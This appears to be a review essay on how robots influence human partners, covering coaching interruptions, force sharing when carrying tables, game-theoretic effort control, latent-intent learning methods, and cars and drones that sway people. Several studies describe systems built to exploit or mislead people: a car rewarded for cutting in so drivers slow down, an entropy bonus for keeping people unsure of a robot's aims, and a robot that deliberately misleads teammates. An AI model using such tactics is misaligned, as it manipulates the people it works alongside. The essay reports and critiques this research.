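In *Socratic*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) built a coach that takes no part in the task and speaks only when it predicts that interrupting will be worthwhile. They tested it in two computer games, which each participant played with a robot teammate. The participant and robot could not communicate, and each saw only part of the map. In Movers, they had to carry three heavy boxes to a truck, lifting each box together. In Flood, a police car and a fire truck had 30 time steps to rescue seven people from three sites. Either vehicle could handle two of the sites alone, but they had to repair a bridge together to reach the third, where four of the people were waiting.

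The coach's main job was to notice when the teammates had different plans. Its training data came from 40 people who played each game four times and marked where they intended to go next. From these recordings, the coach learned how people move when heading for a particular destination. During a new game, it inferred the players' most likely destinations from their moves.

It then estimates the score the team can expect with its current intentions, $g(x)$, and with the best possible pair of intentions, $g(x^*)$. It interrupts if

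$$g(x^*) - g(x) > k + \delta$$

where $k$ is the cost of an interruption and $\delta$ is an extra margin that discourages unnecessary ones. In Movers, the cost was one time step and the margin five, so the coach kept quiet unless it expected to save more than six steps. In Flood, where the team considered a short delay negligible next to a rescue, the cost was zero and the margin 0.1 of a rescued person. When the coach did interrupt, it paused the game, circled its recommendation in red and waited for the player to click "Confirm". The player could still ignore the advice. Seo and colleagues assumed that people would accept it 90% of the time.

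In a randomised trial with 60 people, half had the coach. The score in Movers was 150 minus one point for each step and each interruption. Coached teams averaged 90.8 and the others 78.6 (p < 0.001). In Flood, coached teams rescued an average of 6.1 people and the others 5.3 (p < 0.01). The coach interrupted an average of 3.9 times in Movers and 2.3 times in Flood. Scores in Movers also varied much less with the coach (a standard deviation of 8.4, compared with 21.7 without it), so it may have helped mostly by preventing very bad games.

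Players gave the coach an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 in Movers and 3.3 in Flood. They were least happy with its timing in Flood. One complained that a late suggestion had made them lose a few moves. This kind of advice quickly becomes less useful, and the coach can't detect a mistaken plan until the player has begun to act on it.

The coach could also see the whole map, unlike the players. Players without a coach received no extra information, so some of the improvement might have come simply from showing people where their teammate was. The trial had no group that tested this.

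### Showing the way by moving

A robot can also make its preference visible through its own movement. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, studied this in a room where a person walks to one of four places to hand an object to a mobile robot. The robot predicts the person's path over the next 2.5 seconds and works out where they are heading. If a different place is closer to the robot, it sets its own target between the two:

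$$\text{target} = \gamma \times \text{robot's choice} + (1-\gamma) \times \text{person's choice}$$

The weight $\gamma$ depends on the directions in which the robot and the person are moving. When $\gamma$ is high, the robot heads towards the place it prefers, in view of the person, and when $\gamma$ is low, it goes to meet the person. If the person keeps heading somewhere else, the robot may slow down and ask them to choose.

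Thirty people did four trials with this robot and eight with robots that only followed their movements or predicted them. Bo and colleagues report that people changed course without a word in 54% of cases. In another 30%, the robot went to the person's original destination, and in the remaining 16% it asked aloud. Participants said this robot influenced their decisions significantly more than the other two did. One first thought the robot was going to the wrong place, then realized "it was guiding me by its movements." The method was therefore implicit but not hidden, which matters for whether people find such influence acceptable.

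It is less clear that the team did better. Participants rated this robot higher for its contribution to performance and for the solutions it proposed, yet trials with it took 8.3 seconds longer on average. The robot's preferred place was the one closest to it. If the aim is a quick handover, the robot changed people's behaviour without improving the result. The steering could still be worthwhile if there is another reason to limit the robot's travel, but the experiment didn't measure that. Bo and colleagues leave a comparison with spoken guidance to future work.

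### When to speak and when to act

Telling a partner what to do seems to work best when the instruction is specific and the partner can act on it at once. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (2025) describes tests of a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency medical supplies, at a realistic training event. The cart used either speech or blinking lights to guide staff to the items they needed. Spoken guidance significantly reduced mental demand and effort compared with an ordinary cart. Staff already want to find the item, so telling them where it is saves them from searching.

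A push or a change of direction is harder to interpret, as the silent table robot's partners found when they tried to guess its reasons. But an action can change the situation without anyone having to accept advice. A plate beside the cook makes plating easier whether or not the cook understands why it is there. Nikolaidis and colleagues add that if a pair will carry many tables, the robot might do better to go along with the person and let them see it miss the exit. The person would learn from the failure why the other position is better, though the team would make one bad attempt.

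If a machine can do the whole job itself, it may waste some of its ability by only advising a person. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with an AI system that could recommend moves, comment on their ideas or play on their behalf. People preferred recommendations but gained most, on average, in the game where they could let the system play for them. They were bargaining for themselves, not for a team, so this is only indirect evidence about teammates.

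High compliance also carries a risk, because people may follow bad instructions as readily as good ones. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied how people respond when a family healthcare robot contradicts someone's memory. Participants tended to believe the robot and usually assumed that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether the robot explained itself a little or a lot. In the table experiment, the instruction was always right by the researchers' standard, so the 100% figure doesn't show how many people would have refused a wrong one.

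## Who leads when a person and a robot move an object together

When two people carry a table, they coordinate largely through the table. A tug to the left moves it and shows the other person which way to go. The leader is the partner who sets the motion or the plan, and the follower goes along with it.

When a robot and a person carry an object together, the robot usually follows. *H2-COMPACT* (2025) trained a humanoid robot to help carry a box using recordings of human pairs in which the follower was blindfolded. *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Cordon and Moss, 2025) tested a soft-bodied robot as a follower and compared it with pairs of people in virtual-reality headsets. In those pairs, the leader could see the object and its destination, but the follower could see only the object.

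A robot that leads should have a similar reason, but much of the research starts with the narrower question of how hard each partner pushes. Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012) studied this in *The role of roles*, using a person-sized mobile robot that helped people move a 44 kg table around a cluttered laboratory.

### Many ways to share the same force

The table rolled on casters, so the partners pushed and pulled it without lifting. Each held one end and could apply force lengthwise and sideways. That makes four forces, but a table on a floor can move in only three ways: lengthwise, sideways and by turning. To turn the table or move it sideways, each partner has to supply a particular force at their own end. Lengthwise motion depends only on the sum of their lengthwise forces.

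Suppose the planned motion along this line needs 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water. With the table in the study, friction would take up 14 newtons and the other 6 would make the table speed up gently. Any two forces that add up to 20 produce the same motion. Mörtl and colleagues describe the division with a single parameter, written here as $s$. If the load needs a force $F$, the robot supplies $f_R$ and leaves $f_H$ to the person:

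$$f_R = \frac{1+s}{2}F, \qquad f_H = \frac{1-s}{2}F$$

| s | Person (newtons) | Robot (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | −10 | 30 |

In the last row, the person resists with 10 newtons while the robot pushes with 30. The table moves as before, but 10 newtons from each side only squeeze or stretch it. The researchers therefore kept $s$ between −1 and 1, so that the partners would never work against each other by design.

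The robot also had a planned path and speed for the table, so its share of the effort affected who set the pace. At $s = 1$, a person could hold on and let the table follow the robot's plan, helping only with turns and sideways moves. At $s = -1$, the table moved along its length only when the person pushed it.

### Three rules for the robot's share

Mörtl and colleagues compared three rules. Under the fixed rule, $s$ stayed at 0 whatever the person did.

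Under the continuous rule, $s$ started at −1 and rose as long as the person pushed in the expected direction or did nothing. It fell when the person pushed the other way, and harder pushes changed it faster. With the study's settings, a robot with a passive partner would go from no effort to full effort in 10 seconds. If the person then resisted with 10 newtons, the robot would return to no effort in 5 seconds. With 20 newtons, it would take 2.5 seconds.

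The stepped rule responded to the same signals but had only three levels of effort: none, an equal share and full. It ignored how hard the person pushed. The robot took several seconds to build up to full effort but could drop to none in little more than a second when opposed.

Both of the shifting rules treat inaction as consent, so the robot responds the same way to someone who is content to let it lead and someone who is confused and waiting.

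### What 18 people did with the table

Eighteen people used each rule for three runs. In each run, they moved the table to four marked parking positions and back, and nobody was allowed to talk.

People finished significantly faster with the continuous rule than with either of the others, and they did the least physical work. With the stepped rule, they did the most work, were not significantly faster than with the fixed rule, and felt the least comfortable. Yet the stepped rule also produced the least disagreement, which the researchers measured by how hard and how long the partners pushed against each other, so a lack of opposing force is poor evidence that a partnership is going well. Mörtl and colleagues suggest that people pushed more decisively with the stepped rule because they could perceive the robot's abrupt changes of role. People also felt more in control with it than with the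 continuous rule.

The researchers concluded that the continuous rule was objectively better but that people preferred the fixed one. The average ratings tend to favor the fixed rule, for example on how collaborative the robot seemed. But every significant difference in ratings they list involves the stepped rule, which people found less predictable than the fixed rule and more physically demanding than either alternative. The evidence that people dislike abrupt changes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they would give up speed for a partner that never changes.

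Under the continuous rule, the robot spent most of its time near full effort, and people mostly didn't notice that its role was changing. The researchers think the robot's strong push may have made people feel they should hurry, in which case it steered them by setting a faster pace. The researchers recommend the stepped rule for training, because people who can't perceive a trainer's role tend to go along with the trainer and learn little.

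### Setting the path matters more than supplying the force

Taking over the path seems to bother people far more than taking over the effort. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, gave 26 people a simulated polishing task. A robot arm held the tool, and participants had to remove three patches of damage shown on a screen beneath a clear cover. Pressing on an area that was already clean caused new damage. Each person tried four ways of dividing the work, with these median results:

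| Sets the position | Applies the force | Felt autonomy (1–21) | Frustration (0–100) | Time (seconds) | New damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 20.5 | 24 | 110 | 0 |
| Person | Robot | 18.5 | 29 | 113 | 21 |
| Robot | Person | 6.5 | 66 | 109 | 12,368 |
| Robot | Robot, with the person supervising | 4.5 | 10 | 91 | 5,269 |

When the robot pressed the tool and the person chose its path, people felt almost as autonomous as when they worked alone. When the roles were reversed, they felt far less autonomous and caused significantly more damage. They could hardly change the robot's path, since moving the tool one centimetre off it would have taken about 50 newtons.

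Lost autonomy doesn't fully explain the frustration, however. People felt even less autonomous when the robot did everything, but they were much less frustrated and rated that arrangement as more useful and satisfying. They seem to have disliked having to work hard along a path they hadn't chosen. The robot also had no special knowledge to justify its lead, because the person could see the damage just as well. Mol and colleagues caution that their autonomy questionnaire is new and that 22 of the 26 participants were men.

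### Changing how hard a partner works

The rules for the table responded only to the direction and strength of a push. Li, Carboni and colleagues (2019), in *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, built a controller that estimates the person's strategy behind the push. A person and a robot arm hold the same handle and move it to a target given to both. The robot compares the handle's actual motion with the motion it predicted and uses the difference to estimate how the person responds to errors, as Drnach and Ting (2019) explain in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*.

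In game theory, a game is any situation in which each partner's best action depends on what the other does. A differential game is one in which they act continuously instead of taking turns. The 20-newton load gives a simplified picture of a single moment in such a game. Let $e$ be the shortfall, meaning the part of the 20 newtons that neither partner supplies. Each partner wants to reduce both the shortfall and their own effort, so each chooses a force $f$ to minimise

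$$q\,e^2 + f^2, \qquad e = 20 - f_H - f_R$$

The weight $q$ measures how much a partner cares about the shortfall compared with effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives $f = q\,e$ for each partner, and therefore

$$e = \frac{20}{1 + q_H + q_R}$$

This is a Nash equilibrium: neither partner can do better by changing their own force alone. For a person whose weight $q_H$ is always 2, the outcome depends on the robot's weight as follows:

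| Robot's weight | Person (newtons) | Robot (newtons) | Shortfall (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 16 | −4 | 8 |

The person's objective never changes, but they push four times as hard in the last row as in the first. The robot can also estimate the person's weight from how hard they push. If the shortfall is 4 newtons and the person is pushing with 8, their weight must be 8/4 = 2. The robot can then choose its own weight to draw a target level of effort from the person.

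With a negative weight, the robot pulls away from the goal and makes the person work against it. In the experiments, the controller increased its help when people were too weak to finish the movement, and automatically switched from assisting to opposing them as they improved. This is useful in physical training, where people slack off if a robot does too much. It differs from most steering because the robot lowers current performance, and lowers it more as the person works harder, so that the person can do better later.

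In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2025), people adapted to the robot's behaviour, and the researchers could change how person and robot interacted by adjusting a single assistance setting. In *Rehabilitation as a Game* (2025), Parodi, Viola and colleagues compared "lazy" and "generous" versions of an artificial partner intended for people recovering from a stroke. They have not yet studied the long-term effects.

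People seem to take account of a partner's aims even in their reflexes. In *Involuntary feedback responses reflect a representation of partner actions*, Sullivan and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 48 people, in which pairs controlled one cursor together. When the cursor or a target suddenly jumped, a person's fast, involuntary correction depended partly on how accurate their partner needed to be. A robot that changes its effort may therefore influence a person before they have time to think.

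### When the two pull in different directions

In all these experiments, the partners agreed on where to go. Suppose instead that a person and a robot want to leave a table in spots 40 cm apart. The person pulls toward their spot with 100 newtons for each metre the table is from it, and the robot pulls toward its own spot with 300. The table stops 10 cm from the robot's spot and 30 cm from the person's, where each pulls with 30 newtons in opposite directions and only stretches the table. If the two were trying to pass a pillar on opposite sides, a compromise like this would take them into it.

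The stiffer partner leads, even if the other has better information. The stiffer the robot, the closer the table stops to the robot's target position. At 5,000 newtons per metre, the stiffness of the polishing robot, the table would stop less than 1 cm from that position while the person pulled with 39 newtons.

Engineers use the term "role arbitration" for deciding who should lead. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi make this decision with two kinds of game in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*. In a cooperative game, the partners minimise a combined cost function, while in a non-cooperative game each minimises its own. In the simulations in *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* (2023), the cooperative game was better for a robot that assists and the non-cooperative game was better for a robot that leads.

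But in neither kind of game can the robot tell why someone is resisting. They may have seen an obstacle, changed their mind or lost their footing, and the robot may feel the same force in each case. Under Mörtl and colleagues' shifting rules, the robot gives way to any opposition, which is safe if the person is right but wasteful if only the robot can see the exit. The robot that turned a table with its partner could estimate whether the person would switch, but not why they refused.

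Sometimes only the person has the information that matters, so the robot has no better plan to lead them towards. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum in a Repeated Human-Machine Interaction Game*, give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to reduce the energy a person spends on walking. Their algorithm is designed to reach the wearer's optimum without first working out the wearer's cost function.

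Partners who agree on what to do may also disagree on when to do it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Assist* that robots trained on recordings of teamwork sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready. These robots plan a block of movements at a time. In the recordings, some blocks began while the person was still busy and ended with the handover, so the robots learned to start too early. Xu and colleagues added a correction that works during the task and needs no retraining. In an assembly study with 16 people, the correction let the robot act in longer blocks, and teams worked faster and with fewer failures than with a robot that used only short blocks.

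### Guidance through resistance

A robot can reduce such conflicts by making its plan easier to perceive. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, did this by changing how readily a robot arm moves in different directions. Participants operated the arm remotely to pick up one of three objects on a desk, using either a game controller or a haptic device (a handle that can convey forces to the hand). The robot inferred which object they wanted and blended its own commands with theirs, as earlier systems do.

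The new part is the resistance. While the robot is unsure of the person's goal, it slows the arm according to

$$\text{resistance} \propto d_1 - d_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the person's direction and the one the robot favours. The value of $d_2$ increases with the robot's confidence. If $d_2$ is half of $d_1$, then with the study's settings an arm moving at 10 cm per second meets a resistance of 1 newton in the robot's favoured direction, 2 newtons at right angles to it and 3 newtons in the opposite direction. Once the robot is confident enough, it stops merely resisting and pulls the arm towards its planned position.

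This robot mostly leads people towards what it estimates they already want, but it also uses information they may not have. In certain positions, called singularities, a robot arm can't move in some directions and can behave unpredictably. The operator may not anticipate this, but the robot can calculate it. The robot resists movements that bring the arm closer to a singularity, and pulls the arm away if it gets too near.

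Twelve people each did 36 trials, divided between no assistance, ordinary blending and blending with guidance. Guidance produced the shortest times and kept the arm further from singularities. Ordinary blending also saved time, but it did not noticeably reduce disagreement between the person's commands and the robot's. When people wavered between objects, disagreement was higher with ordinary blending than with no assistance. With guidance, disagreement was significantly lower than in both other conditions. Ten of the 12 people preferred guidance, though nine had a background in robotics.

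The pull also moves the arm towards the goal, so some of the time saved may have come from that help and not from better understanding. The guidance also worked with the game controller, which suggests that people picked up part of it by watching the arm speed up or slow down.

### Leading more than one person

A robot carrying an object with one person can work out that person's force by subtracting its own from the total, but with several people it can't tell from its own sensors how much force each person applied. In *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams*, Kwon, Li and colleagues (2019) studied leadership in groups through movement instead of force. Li, Kwon and Sadigh (2021) extended the work in a paper with the same title.

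In one study, people play a computer game in which they have to gather at one of several goals without communicating. A neural network uses the players' movements to estimate the probability that each one is following another player or heading for a particular goal. The researchers then build a leader-follower graph, which shows who is following whom, by keeping the most likely leader for each player and ruling out circles, such as two players following each other. In games with three people, the graph identified leaders correctly 63% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing.

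Only the robot knows which goal is worth most. It finds the player with the most followers, predicts how each of its possible moves would change the graph of who follows whom, and picks the move most likely to send that player to the best goal. In another test, the robot used the same method to mislead the team, drawing players away from their goals and making the game last longer.

When the robot simply tried to get a simulated player to follow it, the graph's estimate of the probability that the player was following averaged 73%, compared with 26% for a robot that moved at random. But the robot chose its moves to raise this estimate, so the figure is weak evidence that the player was actually following.

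The gains from leading a team to the best goal were small. With two goals, the two versions of the method succeeded in 59% and 57% of 100 games, while a robot that went straight to the best goal and waited there succeeded in 60%. With five goals, they succeeded in 27% and 24%, and the simple robot in 24%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The teammates were also simulated, and the researchers had programmed them to be drawn towards the group. Li, Kwon and Sadigh suggest that the simple robot did well because going straight to a goal already shows the others which goal to head for.

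## Influence over repeated encounters: air hockey, driving and drones

Most of the robots described so far tried to influence a person within a single task. People also change their behaviour between encounters with the same robot, because they remember what it did. In the table experiments, people who had seen the robot give way expected it to do so again, so they refused again. A robot that will meet the same partner many times may therefore benefit from accepting a slightly worse result in one round if that makes the partner's behaviour more useful in the next.

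*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method for learning this kind of influence from experience. LILI can be used with partners or against opponents. Its main test on real robots was air hockey, where the other player is an opponent, so the results are about influence in general rather than steering a teammate.

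### Predicting the next shot

Two robot arms faced each other across the table. One struck the puck and the other learned to block it, with one shot per round. The striker could aim left, middle or right. The researchers programmed it to change its aim after every shot, moving it away from the blocker's last position. The blocker wasn't given this rule. It could sense its own position and how far down the table the puck had come, but not which side the puck was on, so it had to predict the aim.

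The striker's aim is a latent strategy. It stays the same during a round and then changes in a way that depends on what the blocker did. LILI learns to predict the change with two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder:

1. After each round, the encoder takes in the blocker's record of it: positions, movements and rewards. It turns this record into eight numbers, which serve as a prediction of the striker's next strategy.
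2. In the next round, the blocker chooses its movements using its current observations and these eight numbers.
3. The decoder receives the same eight numbers, along with the blocker's state and action at each moment of the new round. From these it predicts the next state and the reward.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the decoder's predictions more accurate.

In symbols, training maximises

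$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p\left(s^i_{t+1}, r^i_t \mid s^i_t, a^i_t, z^i\right), \qquad z^i = \text{encoder}(\tau^{i-1})$$

where $s$, $a$ and $r$ are the state, action and reward at time $t$ of round $i$, and $\tau^{i-1}$ is the record of the round before.

The blocker loses points for being far from the puck, so it loses few points by standing on the left when the shot goes left and more when the shot goes right. The decoder can predict these penalties only if the eight numbers contain information about the aim, so training leads the encoder to include it, without anyone having to label the shots as left, middle or right.

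Prediction alone doesn't produce influence. That comes from the objective for the blocker's policy $\pi$, which adds up the rewards of all future rounds:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \gamma^i \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R(s_t, z^i)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rounds count for less. Every block earned 1 point, and a block on the left earned 1 more. Suppose the current shot comes down the middle. If the puck hits the paddle to the left of its centre, the striker aims left next time, and if it hits to the right, the striker aims right. Either block earns 1 point now, but the next block could earn 2 points on the left and only 1 on the right. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two rounds together are worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 if the next shot goes left and 1.9 if it goes right. A blocker that counted only the current round would have no reason to prefer either. Because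 the discounted total already rewarded steering the striker left, the researchers didn't need to add a separate reward for influence.

### Drawing shots to the left

When the blocker moved at random, it stopped 18% of shots. With a standard reinforcement learning method that didn't model the striker, it learned to cover one half of the table and stopped 44%. With LILI, it stopped 91% of the last 100 shots.

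Good prediction alone could explain this result. For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained a version of LILI that predicted the striker's aim but maximised only the current round's reward. It faced equal shares of left, middle and right shots and averaged 1.0 per round. The full version drew 41% of shots to the left and averaged 1.15. The striker never aimed the same way twice in a row, so at most half of its shots could go left. LILI's 41% is a little under halfway between an even spread (33%) and that maximum.

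The striker's programming suggests how this worked. Once the striker shoots left or middle, it alternates between the two as long as the puck keeps hitting the left side of the paddle. The blocker learned to use the edges of its paddle. This worked against a robot that shot precisely, but people's shots were less accurate and often got past the edge. The researchers judged the full version too brittle to test with people.

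One person, an expert, played against the version without influence. After practising for 10 minutes, the expert took 40 shots, also trying to aim away from the last block. The robot stopped 29, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard method. The 2020 experiments therefore showed that a robot could influence another robot and could anticipate a person's changes of aim, but not that it could influence a person. Xie and colleagues had planned a larger study, but pandemic restrictions on their laboratory prevented it.

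A simulation shows more clearly that influence can mean doing worse in the moment. The robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle. After each round, the target moved clockwise if the robot had finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it had finished outside. The version without influence reached the target accurately wherever it went. LILI deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. It was less accurate but had a shorter distance to travel, so it earned more reward overall.

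LILI still worked when the target's steps varied at random. But when the target reacted to the last 11 rounds instead of just the last one, LILI did little better than the method with no model of its partner. Xie and colleagues expected people to react mainly to recent rounds, for the same reason that the table robot's designers assumed a short memory. LILI also assumes that a strategy never changes during a round, an assumption that a later agent for Overcooked did not make.

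### Holding a partner to one strategy

A robot needs a lot of experience to learn how a partner switches between many strategies and how to respond to each. It needs much less if it can get the partner to stick to one. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a volleyball landing between two players. If one always steps back, the other learns to go for the ball, and neither has to guess what the other will do.

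Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but adds a penalty whenever the partner's predicted strategy changes:

$$R_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,R_{\text{task}} - w\,d(z^i, z^{i-1})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the predicted strategies in two successive rounds, and the designer's weight $w$ sets how much stability matters compared with the task. In most of their tests, the researchers sorted strategies into groups and set $d$ to 1 if the group changed and 0 otherwise.

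In a driving simulation, a fast car repeatedly had to pass a slower one before reaching a hazard in the middle lane. If the fast car moved left early enough, the slower car moved right the next time. Otherwise, the slower car cut into whichever lane the fast car had last used. Of the methods tested, only SILI learned to avoid all collisions.

In another simulation, a speaker used signals to tell the robot which goal to go to, but changed their meanings at random unless the robot passed close by. SILI learned to make this detour after about 250 rounds and then learned what the signals meant. LILI found the detour after about 1,250 rounds but stopped making it, because the detour lowered its reward before it had learned to use the stable signals. A reward for stability can thus keep a robot influencing its partner during an early period when doing so lowers its task reward.

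But a stable partner isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose a partner alternates between two strategies worth 10 and 8 to the team, and the robot could hold them to a third worth 6. Alternating averages 9, but each change costs $w$. The robot prefers the third strategy if

$$6(1-w) > 9(1-w) - w$$

which is true when $w$ is above 0.75. With a weight this high, the robot would fix suboptimal play in place. Wang and colleagues note that stabilising does no harm in the long run if the best strategy is one that the partner can be held to. All their partners were simulated, and they left the question of how to stabilise a person's behaviour to later work.

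### Partners who respond in different ways

LILI and SILI assume that the partner always changes strategy by the same rule. But two people can respond to the same action in opposite ways, and one person can change how they respond. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) therefore gave the encoder the last four rounds instead of one, since a longer record can show which rule the partner is following. The robot trained with several simulated partners, and after each round there was a 1% chance that a different one would take over unannounced.

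When this robot meets someone new, it keeps the movements it has already learned and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then predicts how well each stored movement would work with this person and performs the one with the best prediction. In simulations, this was much faster than learning from scratch.

Eighteen people tested the method by building towers with a robot arm. In each of 35 rounds, the robot pushed four coloured blocks towards the person, some closer than others, and the person stacked them. The robot's reward rose with each block that matched its preferred order, which participants never learned. If someone builds from the bottom up, starting with the nearest block, the robot should put its preferred bottom block nearest to them. If they build from the top down, it should do the reverse.

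Within the 35 rounds, the new method led people to build towers much closer to the robot's preferred one than SILI did. SILI often left all four blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them roughly at random. The new method also worked with people who placed the end blocks first, a pattern it had not been trained on.

This was evidence that such methods can influence people, but it was an easy case. The researchers had told participants which pattern to follow, because they feared that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. Participants had no reason to prefer one tower to another, and so no reason to resist. A robot that could speak might have achieved its target tower in the first round by naming the colours. The reported test, F(1, 88) = 72.06, appears to treat 90 scores as independent, but they came from the last five rounds of only 18 people, so it makes the result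 look more certain than it is.

### Drivers who stop yielding

People may learn to resist a robot's influence when they have a reason to. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a simulated autonomous car. Sagheb and colleagues reported the experiment again in 2025, along with their wider theory.

The car treated each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other makes the best reply. For example, it would pull in front of the driver because it predicted the driver would slow down to avoid a crash. It made the same prediction no matter how often they had met.

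The car and the driver did not share a goal, because the car was rewarded for slowing the driver down. The car lost only 10 points for a collision but assumed that the driver would lose 100, so it calculated that the driver had far more to lose from a standoff.

In the online version, 45 people watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. In the laboratory, 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The researchers compared the first encounter with the last:

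| | Online: choosing to pass instead of yield | In person: distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = 0.248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001 |

Every significant difference showed people passing the car more often or getting further along the road by the end. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. Online participants learned to ignore the car, while those at the wheel learned to anticipate and avoid it. Ten drivers is a small sample, but the result is more convincing because two quite different versions agreed.

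Drivers on real roads also seem to leave less room when they cut in front of an autonomous car than in front of a human-driven one. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, measured these gaps using recordings from Waymo's autonomous cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo car (706 cases) and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car (3,172 cases). The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases at similar speeds.

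Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will brake, or they may have correctly judged that a smaller gap is safe in front of a car that brakes reliably. The second explanation fits the finding that gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were less common in front of the Waymo cars (9.1% compared with 14.4%). The recordings last only seconds and don't follow the same drivers over time, so they can't show whether anyone's driving had changed.

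### When the way people respond also changes

LILI allows for a driver who changes from cautious to aggressive, but it doesn't account for a change in the rule behind such switches. For example, a driver might at first slow down whenever a car pulls in front, then begin to speed up instead after several such encounters.

Sagheb and colleagues therefore give the person two hidden quantities. The first, $z$, is their current strategy. The second, $\phi$, describes how they change strategy in response to the robot, and it can change too:

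$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $s$ is the physical situation, and $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. LILI corresponds to the special case where $\phi$ never changes. The robot keeps a belief about both hidden quantities and plans with the same kind of mixed-observability model as the table robot.

One of the team's simulated drivers normally responds to the car but becomes aggressive if the car has pulled in front in more than three of the last six encounters. Suppose the driver yields each time until then. A car that pulls in every time gets four successes before the driver turns aggressive. A car that pulls in every second time never crosses the threshold, so it gets 50 successes in 100 encounters. A planner that models $\phi$ can learn to hold back like this. In the team's simulations with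 this driver, the full model slowed the driver more than the Stackelberg car did and had fewer collisions. But the researchers wrote the driver's rule themselves and gave the planner a model that could represent it, and real drivers might not fit that model.

The team then tested the model with 20 people, who drove alongside three versions of the car: the Stackelberg car, the same car with small random variations added to its movements, and a car that used the full model. Each person met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for 180 encounters in all.

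All three cars influenced people at first. Over time, drivers found ways around the first two, but the car with the full model continued to hold them back. In both settings, drivers made significantly less progress with it than with either of the others (p < 0.001). At the intersection, it also had fewer collisions than both, but on the highway it had about as many as the car with random variations. As in the tower study, the main tests treated repeated encounters with the same people as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

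Drivers said they changed their behaviour more with the full model and found it harder to predict than either of the others. The researchers had not rewarded it for being unpredictable, and it had the same goal as the other two cars.

### Keeping people in doubt

In their 2022 work, Sagheb and colleagues had made unpredictability an explicit goal. They proposed three ways to achieve it: adding random variation to the robot's movements, rewarding the robot for putting itself in new situations, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure of its aims. The third worked best in simulation. The robot maximises

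$$\text{task reward} + \lambda H(b)$$

where $b$ is the person's belief about whether the robot cares about avoiding a collision and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0 when the person is sure of the answer and 1 when they consider both answers equally likely.

Doubt is effective because a crash is so much worse than a delay. Suppose that getting past the car is worth 5 points to a driver, waiting is worth nothing, and a collision costs 100, as the car in the experiments assumed. If the car doesn't give way, the two collide:

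| Driver's estimate of the chance that the car won't give way | Expected points from trying to pass | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| 10% | −5.5 | 0.47 |
| 50% | −47.5 | 1 |

A driver who is certain that the car will give way should pass, but even 5% doubt makes waiting the better choice. The entropy bonus keeps growing until doubt reaches 50%, so it can reward the robot for causing much more doubt than it needs.

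The team tested the method on 11 people, who carried blocks back and forth across a room while a drone flew across their path. Each person did this 25 times with each of two versions of the drone. The ordinary version backed away whenever someone came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable version switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance, so people couldn't tell how close they could get before it backed away.

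The ordinary drone spent significantly more time backing away than the unpredictable drone, t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001. The researchers took this as a sign that people yielded more often to the unpredictable drone. But the time a drone spends backing away also depends on how close it lets people come, so the measure reflects both the drone's settings and people's reactions. The evidence that the ordinary drone lost influence was also weak. It backed away for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

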